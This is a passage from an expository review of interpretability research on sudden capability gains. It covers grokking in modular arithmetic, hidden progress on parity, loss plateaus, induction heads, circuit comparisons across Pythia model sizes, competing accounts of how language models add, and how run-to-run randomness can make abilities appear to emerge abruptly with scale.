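*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the effect in two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters. Each network was trained on part of a table of results for some operation on two symbols and had to fill in the rest. The symbols were arbitrary, so nothing in the input showed that 13 comes after 12. In the most extreme example, the task was division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps round. Accuracy on the half of the table used for training was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the delay as the ratio of the two times, which here is about 1,000.

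The delay between learning the training examples and succeeding on new ones depends heavily on the amount of data. On a task about reordering five objects, when the training set held 25 to 30% of all possible examples, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to success by 40 to 50%. With much more data, accuracy on training examples and new ones rises together. The delay also depends on weight decay (a rule that steadily shrinks the weights during training) and on the size of the starting weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) removed the delay from arithmetic tasks and produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules.

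A delay between fitting the training data and generalizing does not prove that the network switched to a new algorithm. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, which only fits a weighted sum and has no circuits to replace. Researchers have to look inside the network to show that one mechanism took over from another.

### Addition as rotation

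In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm a small network had learned for addition modulo 113. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Their main network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 hidden units. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and began to succeed on the rest after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

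The network turns each number into an angle. For a number a and a frequency k, the angle is w·a, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores its cosine and sine, which locate a point on a circle. It then computes the point for the sum using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest when c is the correct sum, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

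The calculation is easy to do by hand with seven numbers instead of 113. Take 5 + 4, which is 9, or 2 modulo 7. With k = 1, each number is a seventh of a turn from the next, about 51.4°. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give:

cosine of the sum = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sine of the sum = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

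That point is at about 103°, two places round the circle, so the answer is 2. The table shows each candidate's score, first for one frequency and then summed over k = 1, 2 and 3.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frequency | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Three frequencies | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

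With only one frequency, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well as the answer itself. With 113 numbers and k = 1, they would score 0.998 against 1, so a little noise could change the answer. Other frequencies order the numbers differently round the circle, which separates the neighbours. The network that Nanda and colleagues decoded used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Which frequencies a network ends up using depends partly on chance. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), one frequency comes to dominate each hidden unit of a two-layer network, and the starting weights determine which one.

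Nanda and colleagues tested their account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its outputs greatly increased the loss. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harming performance. When they blocked the directions that carry the five frequencies to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. This is unusually strong evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm, because the predicted parts were both necessary and sufficient.

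### The circuit forms before test accuracy rises

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much the network had relied on them at different points in training. "Restricted loss" is the loss when they kept only those frequencies in the outputs, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task. "Excluded loss" is the loss on training examples when they removed those frequencies. It stays low if the network has memorised the examples, and rises if the network depends on the circuit.

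| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

For about 8,000 epochs, training loss stayed flat while the network moved from remembering the answers to calculating them. The network began to succeed on new examples in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removed the memorised solution. It probably didn't succeed sooner because the memorised solution was still interfering with its answers to unfamiliar sums.

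*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a related explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one that does the same job with smaller weights. Experiments confirmed two predictions of this explanation. A network that has grokked can go back to memorising if it is trained further on too little data, and training on an intermediate amount of data can lead to delayed and only partial success on new examples.

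The measures have limits as evidence of gradual change. Restricted loss is not perfectly smooth, since it bends when grokking begins. More importantly, both measures can be calculated only after decoding the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the sudden improvement would come. In an interview, *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud points out that one could probably define a progress measure for any such transition by taking the distance between the current weights and weights that carry out the algorithm. A smoothly changing measure is therefore weak evidence by itself. The measures used for modular addition are more convincing because they track parts that the network demonstrably depends on.

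*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) suggests that some of the structure is present even earlier. Swaroop trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97, giving some of them wrong answers for up to 30% of the training examples. With 30% wrong answers, the networks got only 0.40% of new sums right. When Swaroop replaced each hidden unit's weights with an ideal wave of the same frequency and phase (its position along the cycle), accuracy rose to 95.8%. The same procedure recovered substantial accuracy from networks that had only just memorised their training data. However, the ideal waves supply much of the algorithm, so the result shows that the weights held the right frequencies and phases, but not that the network had a working circuit.

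To test for usable structure in another way, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, took the hidden units at various points in 20 training runs on addition modulo 31 and fitted a new output layer to them, using only the training examples. The new layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen sums more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did. During the period they studied, training loss varied by less than 8% while the network's accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90%. They used an unusual update rule that moves the weights by a fixed distance however small the error signal is, so ordinary training may not show such a clean separation. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports a related experiment in which freezing a network's deeper layers partway through a run flattened a falling loss, and unfreezing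 them made a flat loss fall. The network's internal features kept improving in both cases.

### Different algorithms for the same task

Networks can also learn modular addition without using rotation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found a second algorithm, which they called the Pizza to distinguish it from the Clock, the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had decoded. Both begin by placing the numbers on circles. The Pizza then takes the midpoint between the two input points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in.

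The Clock algorithm has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm only needs absolute values, which ordinary hidden units can compute easily. Zhong and colleagues found the Clock in a standard transformer and the Pizza in one whose attention they had fixed to be uniform.

The Pizza algorithm has trouble adding numbers that lie opposite each other on its circle. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. The network Zhong and colleagues examined got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Each circle is a complete copy of the algorithm, so accuracy here improves as the network adds copies.

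Many networks used neither Clock nor Pizza. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had clearly circular representations, and Zhong and colleagues left the others largely unexplained. The number of algorithms also depends on how abstractly they are described. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) reports a claim by McCracken and colleagues that transformers and simpler networks all carry out one abstract procedure for modular addition, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. If so, a switch from Clock to Pizza could be described as either a new algorithm or a new implementation of the same one.

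### Hidden progress on parity

Parity is simple enough that theorists can calculate part of the hidden progress directly, whereas modular addition takes a lot of effort to decode. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a single parity task, in which only k of the n random bits in each input counted towards the odd-or-even answer. Michaud and colleagues later combined 500 tasks of this kind.

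A partial solution does not improve a network's accuracy. If three bits matter and the network has found two, its best guess is still right only half the time. With 50 bits there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and accuracy does not show which sets are close to the correct one. Accuracy stayed at chance for most of training and then rose sharply.

Three results suggest that the network was not trying combinations at random until it found the right one. Random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but none of a million repeated runs did. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw. The distance the weights had moved from their starting values also grew steadily while accuracy was flat.

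The weights can make progress because the average error signal differs slightly between bits that matter and bits that don't. Barak and colleagues illustrate this with a single hidden unit whose weights all start at 1. Suppose there are five bits, written as +1 or −1, and two of them matter. Averaged over all 32 strings, their formula gives a first update that raises each relevant weight by 3/16 and lowers each irrelevant weight by 1/16 (before multiplying by the learning rate), although the unit can't compute parity by itself. The difference between the two updates shrinks as the total number of bits (n) and the number that matter (k) grow, so it takes more examples to detect.

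Barak and colleagues also prove, for a simplified network, that accuracy can stay near chance for almost all the time before the network succeeds. This network splits the bits into k groups with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If k is 3 and all three relevant weights equal w, the rate is w². In that case, w grows from 1 to 2 in half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 in a quarter, and from 4 to 8 in an eighth, so it grows without limit within one unit.

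If each group has 100 bits, the 99 irrelevant ones add noise with a typical size of about 10. The network does little better than chance until w reaches a similar size, which takes 0.9 of the unit. w grows continuously, but nearly all the visible improvement happens in the last tenth of the unit.

### Plateaus while the training loss is still high

In grokking, a network does well on its training examples long before it does well on new ones. In other cases, the training loss itself stays high for a long time and then drops. The two can occur separately. When Nanda and colleagues gave their network enough data, the delay between doing well on training examples and doing well on new ones disappeared, but the loss on both still fell sharply after some epochs.

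*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studied a drop of this second kind in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The network received 16 numbers and had to output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For example, an input beginning 3, 16, 5 requires an output beginning 3, 2, 4. Every training step used new examples, so memorising them would not have helped.

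During the plateau, the network had learned the easy part of the task, copying the first number. For the rest of the output, it tended to repeat one token, and its internal representations of different output positions were almost identical. On four-digit addition, the part learned during the plateau was the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. So a network can already do part of a task correctly during a plateau.

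Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that fell on the input numbers needed for each output. It rose gradually from near zero to about 0.8, and was already increasing noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss had barely moved. Multiplying attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start of training made the network learn much faster, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau longer.

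A further test makes it more likely that attention was the bottleneck. When Gopalani and Hu started a new network with the attention part already trained, it learned the rest quickly, with no significant plateau. When they started with the other components trained instead, the plateau remained. Baherwani and colleagues got a similar result on an artificial task so large that their network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased its attention towards the correct pattern, the network began learning immediately.

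Attention should improve slowly at first if several parts are useful only in combination. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reduces the two-layer copying circuit described earlier to two numbers, one for how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token and one for how strongly the second layer's attention depends on matches. The loss is almost flat when both numbers are near zero, so small changes to either one early in training barely reduce it. The loss falls steeply when both reach about 1.

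There is some evidence that language models go through a similar early stage. Gopalani and Hu found that representations of different tokens became nearly identical soon after training began in Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Representations were also nearly identical in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 at step 150, but their similarity had fallen by more than half by step 600. These results show that the symptoms of the plateau occur in language models, but they don't connect those symptoms to any ability that appears later.

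### From training time to model size

The number of parameters did not change during any of these runs, so the network could represent the algorithm from the first step. A limit on what it could represent therefore cannot explain when the sudden improvement came. Most of these experiments varied training time and not model size, so a jump between models of different sizes could have another cause.

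A sudden gain during training can also appear as a sudden gain with scale. On a parity task with 40 bits, three of which mattered, Barak and colleagues found that wider networks generally learned in fewer steps, although the benefit levelled off at large widths. If a researcher trained networks of several widths for the same number of steps and stopped before the narrower ones had learned, accuracy would be near chance up to some width and near perfect beyond it. That width would look like the minimum size for the algorithm. Yet in other experiments, networks with only k hidden units, just enough to represent the parity of k bits, learned the task in some runs.

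Swaroop examined size more directly. As well as training networks, Swaroop built some by hand for addition modulo 97, using waves with random phases. The table shows the average accuracy of the hand-built networks for two types of hidden unit, with the best-performing kind of wave for each.

| Hidden units | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) units | 7% | 19% | 44% | 80% | 98% | 100% |
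| Units that square their input | 20% | 62% | 96% | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |

The networks in each row all use the same algorithm. Each unit's contribution is noisy, and adding units averages out the noise, so accuracy rises gradually with width instead of jumping at a minimum size. Networks with carefully chosen weights might need fewer units than these, which use random phases.

The algorithm that networks learn can also change with size without a jump in capability. Zhong and colleagues varied the width of one-layer transformers from 32 to 512 and blended ordinary attention with fixed, uniform attention in different proportions. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they favoured the Clock. So at some intermediate settings, a narrow network tends to learn the Clock and a wider one the Pizza, although both reach perfect test accuracy.

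## What changes inside a language model when an ability appears

Researchers could decode the single-task networks almost completely because they were small and did only one thing. A language model is far harder to decode because it learns thousands of things at once. So researchers usually pick one ability, look for the parts of the model it depends on, and check whether those parts form when the ability appears.

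### Induction heads

The best-studied example is the copying circuit described earlier. One attention head stores, at each position, the token that came just before it. A second head, the induction head, uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. This works for any pair of tokens, so the circuit is more than a table of common phrases.

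*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked 34 transformers through training. It measured how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which indicates how well the model uses what it has already read. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 while the model read roughly its third to fifth billion tokens, and then stayed the same. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the average loss also showed a small bump.

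The models' new mistakes also suggest that they had started copying earlier text. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They also became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads form when models get better at using earlier text, but this timing doesn't prove that the heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might at that point be learning, more generally, to use one layer's output in another, which would let induction heads and other mechanisms form together. They therefore changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token directly, which lets a single layer do the copying. With this change, one-layer models got much better at using earlier text, which they normally never did, and deeper models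 improved sooner.

They also removed induction heads from trained models. In small models without feed-forward layers, this eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier text. They did not repeat the test on their full-scale models, for which they had as few as 15 saved copies from training. Induction heads are therefore well established as the source of most of this benefit in the smallest models, but the evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

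*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a study of transformers trained to use labelled examples in their input, found signs that the induction circuit replaces a cruder mechanism. First-layer heads helped to reduce the loss on their own early in training, but no longer did so towards the end.

The ability to use earlier text therefore appears abruptly during training, probably because a new circuit forms. However, the ability doesn't jump as parameters are added, since the final difference in loss was about the same across model sizes. The exception is the jump from one layer to two, which fits the proofs about copying but can't explain the jumps in GPT-3, because even its smallest version had many more layers.

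### Grammar in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) went further in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* by interfering with a mechanism while it was forming. They studied BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another might link it to "builds". They call this specialisation syntactic attention structure, and measured it by comparing the heads' strongest links with a standard grammatical analysis of newspaper text.

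In three runs with different seeds, the structure appeared suddenly during a steep drop in loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the models began to improve on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair. The changes were still sudden on continuous measures.

Across seeds, models with more of the structure were no better at language tasks, which still left reason to doubt that it caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised attention between grammatically linked words. The table shows averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. They fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

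| Attention between linked words | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 59% | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 69% | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74% | 75% |

When the penalty lasted throughout training, the models showed no clear sudden change in either the structure or the BLiMP score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. That slightly overstates the result, because the models kept most of their advantage over guessing, which would score 50% on BLiMP. Chen and colleagues accept that a model eventually finds other ways to represent some grammar. Rewarding the structure gave the models more of it but didn't improve their BLiMP score.

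With the penalty in place, the loss dropped earlier, at about 6,000 steps, apparently because the models had learned a competing way to use the context. When the researchers lifted the penalty before this drop, the grammatical structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual, although the resulting advantage faded with longer training. When they lifted it much later, the structure never showed its usual sudden rise. Lifting it during the early drop produced the worst models.

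All of these networks could represent the structure, but whether they learned it depended on what they had learned first. The weak version of the new-algorithm hypothesis describes this kind of failure, although here the researchers caused it deliberately, in networks of the same size.

### Finding the moment an ability appears

Removing or suppressing a part can damage a model in unintended ways. In the Pythia experiment described earlier, Baherwani and colleagues instead took a model without an ability and added the part it seemed to lack. Each of their training runs has 154 saved copies, or checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and one from every thousandth step up to 143,000.

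They tested each ability with a single prompt that has one correct next token.

| Task | What the prompt contains | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8 | 9 |
| Repetition in context | A word made of two tokens, "atten" and "tion", then "atten" again | "tion" |
| Pattern completion | A numbered list | The next number |
| Indirect object identification | John and Mary go to a shop, and John gives a drink to someone | "Mary" |

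A run counted as having learned a task if its final checkpoint gave the correct token the highest probability. To find when this first happened, Baherwani and colleagues tested a checkpoint from the middle of the run, then searched the earlier half in the same way if it succeeded and the later half if it failed. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. The method works only if a model keeps an ability once it has learned it, which they confirmed in practice.

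The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, so exact scoring did not cause the rise. But the rise may have been gradual, because an ability that developed steadily over a billion tokens would look instantaneous at this checkpoint spacing. Pythia models train on about 2.1 million tokens per step, and later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. That is nearly as long as the whole period in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

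### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

An attention head's output is S·V, where S is its attention pattern and V holds the information available from each token. Baherwani and colleagues replaced only S, in four steps:

1. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that succeeded and recorded every head's attention pattern, S′.
2. They ran the same prompt through the checkpoint just before it, which failed. For one head, they used S′·V instead of S·V. V and all the model's weights still came from the earlier checkpoint.
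3. They recorded how much the probability of the correct token changed, then repeated the test for each of the other heads.
4. They took the 16 heads with the largest gains and replaced the patterns of all 16 together.

The analysis excluded any head whose attention to the first token of the prompt had increased at every position. Many transformer heads attend heavily to the first token regardless of the text, and including them would have made the results harder to interpret.

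With all 16 attention patterns replaced, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the difference in probability between the two checkpoints. Replacing fewer patterns recovered less, so the ability depended on several heads together. In the copying task, two of the influential heads spread their attention almost evenly at the earlier checkpoint, but at the later checkpoint one attended to the previous token and the other to the token the model had to copy. In the example with John and Mary, one head placed much of its attention on "John" at the earlier checkpoint and most of it on "Mary" at the later one.

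These results are good evidence that no complete new algorithm formed between the two checkpoints, but weaker evidence that attention caused the change. The later model used all of its layers to work out where to attend, so an improvement in its feed-forward layers could have produced the better attention patterns. The choice of tasks also favours attention as the explanation, because in three of the four the answer is already in the prompt, and directing attention to the right token comes close to supplying it. Replacing attention patterns might help much less with addition, where the model has to compute a number that the prompt doesn't contain.

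Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads for their effect on one prompt, so the same heads may not matter for others. To check, they repeated the selection for other copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models. For a pair of prompts, on average, 23% of the heads selected for either one were selected for both, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The figure ranged from 7% to 46% across the seven runs that could do all the prompts. So the prompts share part of the circuit, but much of it may be specific to one prompt.

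The parts of a circuit may also differ in how reliably they form. In the smallest Pythia model, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at roughly the same point in every training run, according to *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025). But some small models never learned to copy. If those models had the usual previous-token heads, they must have lacked a later part of the circuit.

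Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that all their models have fewer than a billion parameters and that the tasks are simple. A more important limit for explaining jumps with scale is that they moved attention patterns only between checkpoints of the same run, and only in runs that eventually succeeded. The experiment is therefore very informative about abrupt learning, but it doesn't show what the failed runs lacked. Larger models did learn the tasks earlier and more often, which the researchers attribute to faster learning of attention patterns. Their evidence for this explanation comes from artificial tasks, where adding attention heads helped.

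### Breakthroughs that the loss curve hides

Single prompts can reveal only the abilities someone thought to test. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) developed a way to search for sudden changes without choosing the abilities beforehand. They designed it to work even on the "polygenic" tokens described earlier, which depend on several skills.

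Each training step changes all the weights at once. Kangaslahti and colleagues split each change into components along a few dozen fixed directions, chosen because the loss curves most sharply along them. They then estimated how much each direction contributed to the change in a token's loss. The estimate is roughly the slope of that token's loss along the direction multiplied by the distance moved, with a correction for curvature. If the slope is −2 and the weights move by 0.1, for example, the estimate before the correction is a 0.2 drop in loss. They added up these contributions over training to get a separate curve for each token and direction, then used an algorithm to group tokens whose curves had similar shapes.

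They tested the method on a transformer with nine million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the sums that needed a carry. The highest share of carries in any group was 51%, compared with 97% when they grouped tokens by the new curves. About 36% of the new groups also showed a sudden change after the average loss had levelled off, while none of the ordinary groups did. In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups of tokens that shared a grammatical role, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

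This supports the idea that a smooth curve can hide separate events. But the model's actual loss on those tokens fell more smoothly, so the result does not show that the model suddenly became better at carrying. A sudden gain along one direction can coincide with slower changes along the others. The 97% figure comes from the best of many groups, and the researchers had first excluded, for each direction, the tokens whose loss rose along it (nearly half on average). The study used only one small model for each kind of data, so it cannot show whether these hidden changes depend on model size.

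### Circuits in larger and smaller models

If larger models succeed because they use new algorithms, their circuits should differ from those of smaller models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared the circuits that Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters use for four simple tasks: the John and Mary task, choosing a pronoun to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a year so that a war ends after it begins.

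For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. To test a candidate set, they replaced the values passing through all the other connections with values from a misleading prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still answered correctly, the chosen connections were evidently enough for the task.

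They examined the John and Mary circuit most closely. It works in three stages:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. A second group uses this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. A third group, the name-mover heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output, while other heads lower the probability of the repeated name.

The same general procedure appeared in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each stage, the expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect that Tigges and colleagues measured, and for more than 70% at the last stage. The models differed in small ways. For example, the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect repeated names. Larger models also tended to use more parts for the same task.

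Individual attention heads changed roles even when the procedure stayed the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name-mover after about four billion tokens and stopped acting as one at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. So a change in which heads perform a task isn't enough to show that a model has switched algorithms.

Tigges and colleagues found that models of different sizes usually learned a task after about the same amount of text, whereas Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned earlier. The two results may be compatible, because Tigges and colleagues included much larger models and found that, beyond a certain size, extra parameters no longer made learning faster. On the John and Mary task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at a speed closer to that of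 the 160-million-parameter model. Most of Baherwani and colleagues' models were below the size at which extra parameters seem to stop helping. They also averaged over ten runs, which makes a difference in speed easier to detect.

The similarity of the circuits counts against the idea that larger models routinely replace their algorithms. But Tigges and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that small models could do, and most model sizes ended up performing about equally well. We would least expect a new algorithm on such tasks. Tigges and colleagues say harder tasks, with more possible solutions, might show a different pattern.

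### How language models do arithmetic

Addition is a better test because it produced one of the clearest jumps in GPT-3. Researchers disagree about how general language models add numbers, even when they study the same models.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic using a "bag of heuristics", or many rough rules. They studied GPT-J (six billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. In each model, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operation to the last position, where feed-forward layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 hidden units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get most answers right.

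Many of these units respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one unit responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another might respond because the first number is even. Each unit makes a range of answers slightly more probable, and together they raise the probability of the correct answer, 158, the most. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to such a pattern.

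The researchers then switched off the units for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. Switching off units for all the patterns that a problem fitted reduced performance much more, in the 70-billion-parameter model as well as the smaller ones.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that language models add using a method close to the Clock, the rotation algorithm that small networks learn for modular addition. They tested three models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

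In their account, a model represents a number a by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together these form a kind of helix, with coordinates a and, for each period T, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T). To add 57 and 38, the model would rotate each circle by 57 and then by 38. The circle of period 10 gives a last digit of 5, and the circle of period 100 gives 95. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on all four circles, so only the line can separate them.

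To test whether GPT-J uses a helix to represent numbers when it adds, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with one number changed, then replaced its internal representation of that number with a helix fitted to the original number's representation. This had 86% of the effect of restoring the original representation itself. A general-purpose summary that also had nine components had 74% of the effect, and a polynomial had 37%. They also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the last position, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

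The two accounts overlap. For example, one treats a unit that responds to even numbers as a rough rule, and the other treats it as reading the circle of period 2. They differ on whether the model forms a single representation of the sum before it answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence that GPT-J does, which independent rules would not require. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and a collection of rough rules might perform it. The helix also worked less well than the general-purpose summary on three of the five other tasks they tried, including integer division. Nikankin and colleagues covered all four basic operations, so their account may better describe arithmetic in general, even if the core of addition is more orderly.

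A collection of rules should grow gradually, and Nikankin and colleagues found that it did. In Pythia-6.9B, the final set of units built up steadily during training, with no sign that it replaced an earlier mechanism. But their analysis starts at step 23,000, after about 48 billion tokens of training, which was the earliest checkpoint they examined with good arithmetic performance. It therefore shows how the mechanism developed after that point, but not whether it first appeared suddenly.

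### The comparison these studies lack

None of these studies compares the internal workings of two models, one smaller and one larger than the size at which an ability suddenly appears. The teams led by Olsson, Chen and Baherwani explain changes that happen during training. The arithmetic studies cover only models that can already add, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms.

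The John and Mary task is a possible place to start. Tigges and colleagues found that the 160-million-parameter Pythia model learned it but the 70-million-parameter model did not, so they left the smaller model out of their comparison of algorithms. A closer examination of the smaller model might show that it had the heads for detecting repeated names but no name-movers, which would favour a missing component as the explanation, or that it had every part in a weaker form, which would favour gradual improvement.

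Researchers can't copy attention patterns directly from the larger model into the smaller one, because the two models' layers and heads don't match exactly. They could copy patterns from a successful run into a failed one of the same size, but different heads may do the same job in separately trained networks. They would first have to identify what each head does in both runs, then test whether supplying the missing part gives the failed run the ability.

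## Training the same model many times from different random starts

When two networks of the same size train on the same data and only one learns an ability, the difference is due to chance. Most scaling plots can't show this because they include only one run per size, usually to limit cost. For example, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a single run for every experiment and cites the expense.

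### How a gradual change in luck produces a jump

Suppose a network scores 90 on a test if it learns an ability and 5 if it doesn't, and that its chance of learning the ability grows with its size.

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 22 | 5 |
| Second | 40% | 39 | 5 |
| Third | 60% | 56 | 90 |
| Largest | 80% | 73 | 90 |

The mean score rises by 17 points with each increase in model size. The most common score jumps from 5 to 90 between the second and third sizes, but only because the chance of success rises above one half there.

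A researcher who trains one network per size gets a score of either 5 or 90 at each size. In about 54% of such series, the score jumps once, at any of the three steps between sizes, and never drops. In another 39%, the score drops at least once as the model grows. Averaging three runs per size doesn't help much, because the average can only be 5, 33, 62 or 90.

### Counting and adding beyond the training length

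In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues at Harvard looked for this pattern by training small transformers from scratch with hundreds of seeds. In the counting task, the network received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to write out every number from the first to the second. They trained it on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested it on sequences of 60. In the addition task, the network wrote the answer backwards, with markers to help it line up the digits. They trained it on lengths of up to 35 and tested it at length 40.

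Testing beyond the training length shows whether a network has learned a general procedure or something narrower. Lee and colleagues trained a network on sums of up to seven digits, and it failed with eight digits. Zhao and colleagues found that one-layer networks of every width counted almost perfectly at length 30 and failed at length 60.

The researchers varied width and depth separately. To vary width, they trained six-layer networks with one to 12 attention heads per layer. To vary depth, they trained networks with one to 12 layers and eight heads per layer. At many of these sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. By choosing seeds after seeing the results, the researchers could plot either a steady rise or a sudden break from the same collection of runs.

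A run on addition counted as successful if its accuracy was above 20%. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually with model size, even where the most common result jumped, except between two and three layers, where both changed sharply.

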